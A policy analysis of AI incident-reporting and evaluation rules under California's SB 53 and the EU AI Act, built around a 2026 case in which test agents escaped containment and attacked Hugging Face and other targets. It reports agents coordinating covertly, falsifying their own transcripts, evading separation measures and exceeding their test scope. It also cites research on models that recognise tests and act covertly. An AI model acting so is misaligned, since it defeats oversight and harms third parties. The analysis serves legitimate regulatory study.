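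Three states may also each receive a report about the same incident. As with cyber incidents, the second and third reports add little unless they contain something new. Sharing what one state learned from an investigation would help more. Narayan suggests that states could, without passing new laws, exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

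### Who will be allowed to act

SB 53's evidence is valuable to California only if the state can still change its AI rules, and the federal government has tried to limit that power. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that some states, including Illinois, were still legislating six months after the order. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law in July 2026, he argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

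How federal preemption would affect the value of SB 53's evidence depends on what Congress overrides. A federal law could stop states from restricting AI models but leave state reporting requirements in place. California could then no longer use the reports to set its own restrictions, but they could still inform Congress, since SB 53 lets officials send incident reports to the federal government. A law that also ended state reporting without replacing it would eliminate the evidence. If Congress instead created a national reporting requirement, the information would go to a government with more power to act and might be worth more than it is now.

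Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three state laws let developers meet certain state obligations by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. In California, this could save developers duplicate work but leave the state with less information, because the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute even if that rule doesn't send California any reports. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so federal agencies could limit what California learns without any new law from Congress.

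California is still making decisions that the reports could inform. In November, about six weeks before the first annual summary of incidents is due, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include state-set safety standards and wider incident reporting.

Developers could also challenge the duty to report under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a state can generally make a business disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its products if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts are more skeptical when a law makes a company express an opinion.

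In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against the state in two such cases. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The state wanted to help consumers make informed choices, but the court found that the law probably demanded more than this purpose required. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required companies to assess whether their online services exposed children to harmful content. The court objected to making companies give opinions about lawful speech, but indicated that requiring them to assess and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

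xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a more closely related case in December 2025. It sued over a separate California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and would expose trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and was unconvinced that consumers could make no use of the information.

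These cases suggest that different parts of SB 53 carry different legal risks. Release dates and intended uses are plainly factual. An assessment of catastrophic risk involves more judgment, so a developer could call it a compelled opinion. But the assessment concerns the dangers of the developer's own product, not which lawful speech the company finds objectionable, so the requirement should be easier to defend than the laws in the two Ninth Circuit cases.

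To defend a disclosure duty, the state has to identify an interest that the information serves, which pushes it to explain who will use the information and why. SB 53's findings help the state do this because they refer to both the public and the government. But a court asks only whether the duty fits that interest closely enough, not how likely a report is to change a decision, so a duty could survive a constitutional challenge and still produce information of almost no value.

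## Evaluation and reporting duties under the EU AI Act

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers to test their models to an outside standard, whereas California's SB 53 lets each large developer choose how to assess the catastrophic risks the law lists. The EU requirement can therefore produce information that a developer might otherwise have chosen not to create. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so advanced that harm from them could spread widely through society. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

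Article 55 applies to the provider, the company that places the model on the EU market. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

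The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and which companies can choose to sign. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code sets out one way to comply with Article 55. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, but Meta has not. The Code works a little like a penalty default, because a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way and may, according to the Commission's guidelines, receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

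### What providers must test

Signatories must examine four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other risks. During development they run quick, often automated tests at points they chose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Before the model goes on the market, they must complete a full assessment that includes open-ended testing, because testers using a fixed list of questions find only the dangers its designers thought of.

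A model may fail a test because its testers gave it a poor prompt or too few tools. "Elicitation" is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Under the Code, a provider must explain how it elicited the model's abilities, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. Kodama and Chen list what evaluators should have, where appropriate: versions of the model with minimal safeguards, its written reasoning, its internal activations, and at least 20 business days before release. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe.

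These rules address the weakness of REACH, which companies could satisfy with a poor file. For each relevant evaluation, the provider must give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the office asks. An expert who reads them can see whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because it ran out of time. But the provider still chooses most of the tests, and "state of the art" is a vague standard in a field with few agreed methods.

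### How much an evaluation reveals

Even a thorough evaluation is informative only if dangerous models tend to get different results from safe ones. One reason they may not is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. People scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at recognizing tests.

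Recognizing a test also changes how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its user, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models acted covertly less often when their reasoning showed that they suspected a test, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

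This matters most for tests of what a model tends to do. A model can't fake an ability it lacks, so a successful hack in a test is strong evidence that it can hack. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have held back or its testers may have done a poor job of eliciting the ability.

The other problem is saturation, when nearly every new model passes a benchmark and the scores no longer separate them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reported that the model had saturated all of the company's existing cyber evaluations, so they could no longer track progress. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed some level of ability, but not how far past that level it is, which a regulator would need to know to choose between a mild rule and a strict one.

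The hypothetical regulator from the first section can illustrate the losses from these problems. The chance of danger is 10%, the harm would be 100, and a rule that prevents the harm costs 15.

| Evaluation | Flags if dangerous | Flags if safe | Probability of danger after a flag | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 70% | 10% | 44% | 4.6 |
| Half of the dangerous models it would catch recognize it and behave well | 35% | 10% | 28% | 1.6 |
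| Four fifths of them do so | 14% | 10% | 13% | 0 |
| Saturated, so it flags most new models | 95% | 80% | 12% | 0 |

The zeros assume that the regulator knows how poor the test has become. An evaluation that the regulator trusts too much can be worse than none. Suppose the prior is 20%, so that the regulator would impose the rule without any test, for an expected loss of 15. If it believes that the test still catches 70% of dangerous models, but the test really catches 14%, it will drop the rule after every clean result and the expected loss will rise to 18.8.

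The Code partly accounts for this. When a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for poor elicitation and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. It must also update its report if new findings undermine the evaluations behind it. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but the evidence above suggests it should be large for tests of a model's tendencies.

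Testing can also do harm. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes how a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. The expected net benefit of a mandatory evaluation should therefore subtract the expected harm from running it as well as its price.

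### Who sees the results, and when

The provider's managers see the results first. Under the Code, they may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable under the criteria in the company's own safety framework. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

The provider then puts the results in a Safety and Security Model Report, along with its reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would stop being valid. The AI Office gets the full report, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise, and the public gets at most a summary. For its most capable models, a provider must normally update the report every six months.

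A provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and its report is due only by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The report therefore usually reaches officials too late to inform a decision about release. It can inform a decision to restrict or recall the model, but by then businesses may depend on the model. NICE found it much harder to withdraw a drug than to refuse one, and the AI Office may have the same difficulty. If anyone can download the model's weights, a recall would achieve little.

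The office can also evaluate models itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand any access that the provider's own employees have, including to the weights, and can make the provider turn off logging that would reveal what officials are testing. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act. This is the strongest power over AI models in any of the laws discussed here, and it means that a pre-release warning from a whistleblower or another source can inform the office's decision whether to block a model.

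### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to models, require providers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

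The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

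The most important use of the powers so far concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during the summer. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The office does not appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model by early December.

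The AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended 100 for the AI safety unit, and they assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the chapter. On that assumption, the evaluation unit has between two and seven people for each provider, which is enough to read every report but not to repeat many of the tests. The experts also warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. Unless the threshold is raised, the office could, like the European Chemicals Agency, have far more files than it can check.

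### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A system is a finished product such as a chatbot, whereas Article 55 regulates the model inside it. The definition therefore fits poorly when a model does something alarming before anyone has built a product from it, or before any harm has occurred.

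The Commission's guidelines fill part of the gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code does the same and sets deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
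| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The shorter deadline for reporting a hack than a death can be justified because an attack may still be spreading, as may the incidents that CISA wants reported within 72 hours.

The first report can be incomplete. The provider must update it at least every four weeks and send a final version, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Officials therefore get both a quick notice and a slower investigation, whereas EPA's model compared quick and slow toxicity tests as alternatives. Providers must also keep their records for at least five years, a requirement that critics of the American laws had asked for.

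Providers do not have to report near misses separately or by any deadline. The AI Office may still learn of one through an updated Model Report, because the Code lists a near miss involving the model "or a similar model" as an example of a reason to update. But the provider has to update the report only if it decides that the event seriously weakens its case that the model is safe. Leaving this to the provider's judgment is a significant weakness, because near-miss reports can be worth far more than reports of severe harm.

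The Act's reach is least clear for models that have not been released. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that this puts testing outside the Act. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", and the Code covers the whole life of a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also interprets "placing on the market" to include models that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

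For a model that never reaches the market, the lawyers seem to have the better argument, because the exclusion is in the definition on which every other duty depends. "Development" can be read as referring to the earlier history of models that companies do release. A model that already writes a provider's commercial software may well be covered, but a model that escapes during a test probably isn't, at least until the provider releases it. Companies have had to guess whether they must report incidents. OpenAI filed a serious incident report over the Hugging Face break-in, which *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests the Act may not have required. It filed none over a later incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

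### Informing the regulator and restraining the provider

Both justifications for AI mandates apply to Article 55. An evaluation can give the AI Office new information, and it can also lead a provider not to release a dangerous model. The second benefit also comes from information, but it is a direct effect because the provider makes the decision.

Only evaluations that a provider would not have run anyway count toward either benefit. The leading developers were already testing for dangerous abilities before the Act applied, so the Act probably adds most at companies that had been testing less, and for dangers that developers have little commercial reason to measure. It also adds outside evaluators and raw samples, which make it harder for providers to misrepresent the results.

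The two benefits can also conflict. A provider must write a Model Report only for a model it puts on the market. If an evaluation goes so badly that the company shelves the model, the law has reduced risk directly, but the AI Office may never see the result. Officials therefore receive reports mainly on models that providers have judged acceptable, and a legislator who read only those would underestimate how dangerous the technology is becoming. The Code slightly reduces this problem by making providers estimate when they will reach the next level of risk. Requiring a short report on any model that a provider holds back for safety reasons would help more.

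Mandatory evaluation is therefore easier to defend for its direct effect, provided companies take their own criteria seriously. Incident reports come after the harm or breach and are useful mainly to people who can prevent the next one, so they are easier to defend for the information they provide.

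## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies one of the two models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month. The other was a more capable internal model.

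California's SB 53 produced no report on the attack, and OpenAI sent the European AI Office a report that it may not have been required to send. Yet within four months, Governor Newsom had revived a shutdown requirement that he had vetoed in 2024, and California had sued OpenAI. Almost all of the information behind those decisions was obtained by means other than the reporting laws.

### Who learned what, and when

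Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the victim, described the attack in a blog post on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced that its own models had escaped and carried it out. OpenAI promised a technical report after it had reviewed the incident with help from outside advisers, but it gave no date, according to Fortune (2026).

In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had worked together through message boards. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same month. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, whereas early coverage had described an attempt to steal the answers.

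| Date in 2026 | What came out | Route |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | The attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face's blog |
| July 21 | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI's public statement |
| Within days | Models at Anthropic and Meta had also broken out | The two companies' statements |
| August | The agents had coordinated, and how many took part | OpenAI staff, then METR |
| September 4 | OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May | A published report |
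| By September 7 | The AI Office had an incident report from OpenAI | Report to the regulator |
| September 11 | OpenAI agents had targeted the RubyGems software registry in May | Outside security researchers |
| September 30 | OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations of misaligned activity | OpenAI's public statement |

The oldest incidents were the last to become public. RubyGems is a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents flooded it with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI disputes part of this. According to Euractiv, it said the agents had performed harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. A European Commission spokesperson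 confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident.

OpenAI also filed no incident report about the German website, Euractiv reports, although thousands of agents had allegedly ignored instructions and taken control of the site. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he probably meant the one about Hugging Face. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it reported a third case, the June breach of an Australian government health portal.

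Prompt reports on the two May incidents could have reached officials weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Office could not yet have forced OpenAI to do anything, because its enforcement powers began only in August, but it could have asked how OpenAI was containing its agents. This assumes that OpenAI had noticed what the agents were doing, since a duty to report does not help with incidents the developer misses.

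### A threshold too high and a report that depended on luck

California judged that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported. The law's closest category covers models that deceive their developer, and it is the only one that doesn't require harm. Some of the agents falsified their own transcripts and got around measures meant to keep them apart. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it is debatable whether an attack on one company's servers demonstrates such an increase.

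SB 53's computing threshold may have been another obstacle. Public data do not confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack was above it. If the model was below it, California would have no right to a report on what the model did, even if the state removed the harm requirement.

Herbosch thinks "property" in the EU's definition of a serious incident probably means physical objects, which would exclude the attack. But Herbosch argues that OpenAI still had to report the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission's guidelines give a model copying itself out as an example of such a breach, which implies that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts.

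Herbosch's argument also depends on which models took part. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model, so the Act may not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on July 9, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Its involvement brought the incident under the Act, so OpenAI also had to report what the internal model had done. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a good argument for not reporting the incident.

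It is hard to tell how much the AI Office learned from the report, since it could also read about the attack in the news. But officials still lacked some basic facts months after the attacks. In formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, they asked whether the breaches had affected any organizations in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January.

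### The decisions that followed

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. OpenAI already knew what its agents had done, so no government report played a part in the request.

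Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, giving state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, including outside evaluation of models, independent checks on developers' safety frameworks and a way to shut a model down in an emergency. He also asked them how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

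Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed the company, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

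| Decision | Information behind it | Did an AI reporting law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request, August | OpenAI's knowledge of its own incident | No |
| Executive Order N-9-26, September | Public disclosures about several incidents | No |
| Attorney general's investigation, September | Public disclosures about the attack | No |
| Attorney general's subpoena, October | The same disclosures, and what they left out | No, but OpenAI has to answer the subpoena |
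| AI Office's formal requests, October | OpenAI's incident report, volunteered documents and news coverage | Partly, if the AI Act applied |
| California's lawsuit, November | Public disclosures and perhaps OpenAI's answers to the subpoena | No |

California made OpenAI hand over information, but only after the incident was public, and it used the attorney general's general powers to do so. Under SB 53, lawmakers will receive an annual summary of reported incidents, but not until January 2027. The law still helped indirectly. The worst known incident fell below its written threshold, so Newsom and the legislature could see exactly which provision needed to change.

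The attack on Hugging Face was one of several hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that prompted Newsom's executive order. Earlier in September, a researcher had also resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill all humans", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in AI development. Newsom might have revived some of the vetoed ideas without the Hugging Face attack. The request for wider incident reporting is the part of the order most likely to have depended on the attack, since the order was aimed at incidents of that kind.

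Newsom had vetoed the 2024 bill partly because he wanted empirical evidence, and the 2026 incidents provided some. They show that containment failed at more than one company and that agents can coordinate without permission, which supports stricter security during testing and a duty to report escapes. The attack is weaker evidence about how released products behave, because OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the evaluation.

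In November, the Governor of California published recommendations that go well beyond containment. They include giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. The attack on Hugging Face is a weak reason for such a cap, though there may be good reasons for one.

The recommendations are not yet law. *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on them, and that Newsom planned another executive order so that agencies could start preparing before the bills pass. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law. The disclosures have changed what California's leaders propose, but they will have value as information only if the resulting laws are better than those California would have passed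 without them.

### The proposed amendments to SB 53

The most detailed answer to Newsom's order on incident reporting is the Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. It would make four kinds of event reportable whether or not anyone is hurt:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to the weights of an unreleased model, or alters or copies them.
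- A model gets around its developer's controls.
- A model carries out a cyberattack autonomously.
- A model damages or disrupts critical infrastructure.

A developer can observe each of these, so it would not have to decide whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those that are small, internal or still in training. Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else they consider materially important to public safety, public health or national security. The state's Office of Emergency Services could add categories without new legislation.

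The institute would require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to stop them from avoiding reports by not looking for incidents. It would also replace the confidential summaries of internal use with quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk.

SB 53 currently requires an incident report to include only the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. Even if OpenAI had filed such a report in July, the state could have learned far less from it than from METR's investigation a month later. The institute therefore proposes letting the Office of Emergency Services demand records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, and use outside experts to help examine the systems involved. Developers would have to keep the evidence for five years.

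SB 53 does not allow the office to send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness. Allowing this may be the most valuable of the changes, because companies that run similar tests can act on a warning at once. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts within days of OpenAI's statement. The two companies may already have known about those breakouts, but a public warning gives every developer a reason to check its records.

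OpenAI's much narrower proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information. The table applies both proposals to the four OpenAI incidents. The entries are inferences from public information, except for the state's view of the Hugging Face attack.

| Incident | SB 53 today | OpenAI's proposal | Institute for Law & AI's proposal |
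|---|---|---|---|
| German website, May | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| RubyGems, May | Probably not | Only if agents tried to steal credentials | Probably |
| Australian health portal, June | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Hugging Face, July | No | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's definition would cover the incident that is already widely known but might miss the two that could have served as early warnings. It would also leave OpenAI to decide whether its agents had tried to steal credentials at RubyGems, which it and the outside researchers disagree about.

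### Burden and overreporting

Some critics worry about the cost to smaller companies. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who suspects that OpenAI's request could hold back its competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, said rivals may not have the systems and resources to absorb the cost. OpenAI said its new security measures had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research.

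Those are mostly the costs of monitoring and securing models, which a company pays whether or not it files reports. Reports are cheap by comparison. The Commerce Department's abandoned rule would have taken each AI developer about 333 hours a year, and several times that would still be a small expense for a company that trains models above SB 53's threshold. The burden objection is therefore stronger against OpenAI's request for mandatory monitoring than against a wider duty to report. But the two are hard to separate fully, because a developer can't report escapes it can't detect.

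Overreporting is the more serious problem for the institute's proposal, mainly because of the trigger for a model "getting around its developer's controls." That could mean anything from an escape onto the internet to an agent editing a file it was told to leave alone. Cyberattacks and stolen weights should be rare, but a company running thousands of agents might see minor violations like the file edit every day.

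Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Office of Emergency Services can closely examine 50 reports a year and that one report it receives reveals a dangerous flaw. If it gets 100 reports and picks at random, it has a 50% chance of examining that one. If it gets 2,000, the chance falls to 2.5%. The office would not pick at random, but a "short and plain" description gives it little to sort by.

The number of reports need not be that high. OpenAI notified 100 outside organizations, which roughly indicates how many of its cases affected anyone else, and an office could read 100 reports. California could require an immediate report when a model affects systems outside the company or disables its own monitoring, and let developers list lesser violations in the quarterly report. It could also count the actions of many agents as one incident when they have a common cause, so the attack on Hugging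 Face by 700 agents would produce one report.

Agreeing on the wording may take longer than the bills' supporters hope. In a comment, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared a federal AI proposal with the 2022 law on cyber incident reporting, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. The institute's near-miss duty raises a different difficulty because it depends on what the developer believes to be important. If a developer didn't report an event, the state would have to prove that the developer had believed it was important.

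### Whether companies would have told anyway

An opponent of new mandates can point out that the public learned about the most important AI incident of the year without one. OpenAI announced it, allowed outsiders to investigate and described it at a security conference, and two competitors then made their own disclosures. On this view, SB 53's failure to produce a report did little damage.

The incident is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure works. OpenAI could choose what to announce on July 21, but Hugging Face had already published its account, so silence would have been risky. The RubyGems case better shows what happens without that pressure. The public learned of it only after about four months, when outside researchers disclosed it.

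Access for outside investigators also depends on the company. Duball reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One, by their own account, was the company's contact for METR and another auditor, Redwood Research, during the review of the attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make employees elsewhere more careful about what they tell outside evaluators.

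Companies may also become less willing to disclose incidents after seeing OpenAI face a state lawsuit and a possible EU investigation. In a hypothetical case, disclosing an incident costs a developer $50 million in legal fees and lost business, while being found out later costs $80 million. Staying silent is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of being found out is below 62.5% (50 divided by 80).

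| Rule | Silence is cheaper if the chance of being found out is below |
|---|---|
| No duty to report | 62.5% |
| Duty with a $1 million fine, the maximum under SB 53 | 61.7% |
| Duty with a $300 million fine | 13% |
| No fine, but protection that cuts the cost of disclosure to $20 million | 25% |

SB 53's maximum fine barely changes the calculation, even for an incident that clearly meets its threshold. A fine of $300 million, close to the EU maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, has a much larger effect, as does legal protection for companies that come forward. Herbosch suggests that the EU could offer a safe harbor like the one in aviation, where people who report an incident are protected from sanctions. Under the Code of Practice, a report is already not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Code does not rule out the AI Office using what it learns.

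A safe harbor could make a negligent developer less careful by sparing it a penalty. California could limit the protection to fines over the reported incident and still let victims sue. Developers would then keep much of their incentive to prevent attacks and have more reason to report them, particularly in cases like RubyGems, where a company may reasonably expect that nobody outside will ever connect the incident to its models.

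## Economic models of learning before wide release

Most AI reporting laws let a developer release a model and inform officials about it at release or afterward. Some economists have studied a stricter rule, under which the developer first tries a product on a limited group and the government uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release. Such a rule requires someone to make a decision when the information arrives, which reporting duties often do not.

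### The two-stage rule

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a single developer that has already designed an AI product. Each person who uses the product benefits from it but may also harm the whole population, for example by helping spread false information. Nobody knows how large the harm is. The developer captures the users' benefit through the price and bears at most its own small share of the harm. The developer is at least as optimistic as society about the harm, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic it is.

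The model has two periods. In the first, the regulator either permits full release or limits the product to a number of test users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, but it causes more harm if the product is dangerous. In the second period, everyone sees the results, and the regulator either permits sale to the whole population or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator should permit full release at once if the expected benefit already exceeds the expected harm, and require a test otherwise. The test stage resembles NICE's option of funding a treatment only for patients in a study.

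Developers sometimes restrict a release without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, which gave only a limited group access to the Claude Mythos model. Their economic model predicts such voluntary tests, but also that developers will often test on more people than society would want.

A simpler policy would be to let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm. This works in the model if developers and society agree about the risk and developers can pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product earns 30 and society thinks it has a 40% chance of causing harm of 100. The expected harm is 40, so society would rather the product not be released. A developer that puts the chance at 10% expects to pay only 10, so it releases the product anyway. Liability also fails if the developer agrees about the risk but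 has only 50 to pay with, because it then expects to pay 20 and still releases the product. *Certified Safe* (2024), which compares liability with approval rules for AI, adds that negligence would be very hard to prove for AI models that experts understand poorly.

The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the expected harm, using its own estimate. A charge of 40 would stop the release in this example. But it would not lead to a test of the right size, because an optimistic developer expects good results and large sales afterward, so it wants a bigger test than is best for society. To correct for this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more, and every developer would then claim to be pessimistic.

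A limit on the number of test users avoids this problem. In the model, the chance that a test on m people produces information is (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number needed to be certain of learning something and α is less than 1. If N is the whole population, the best number of test users, up to a maximum of κ, is

m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

Λ compares the expected later gain from the information, per person in the population, with the expected net harm from adding one test user now. Suppose N is 100 million, κ is 100,000, α is 0.5 and society's Λ is 0.001. The best test has 25,000 users and a 50% chance of producing information. A developer more optimistic than society, with a Λ of 0.0016, would want 64,000 users, and one with a Λ of 0.002 would want 100,000. The same tax per user would affect the two developers differently, but under a limit of 25,000 users both would choose 25,000. The regulator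 doesn't need to know what either developer believes, only that both want at least that many users.

The result depends heavily on that last condition. If a developer is more cautious than the regulator and wants only 10,000 users, the limit won't make it test more. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge every outcome by society's beliefs, so if the optimistic developer turns out to be right, the limit they consider best will have been too strict.

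In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found instead that regulatory approval was not enough, and that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. Developers in that version also chose how novel to make their product, and those that needed approval still had a reason to build something too risky. The main model in the 2026 version takes the product as given. Real developers do choose what to build, so approval at release probably needs to be combined with liability or an earlier check.

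### When a decision can't be undone

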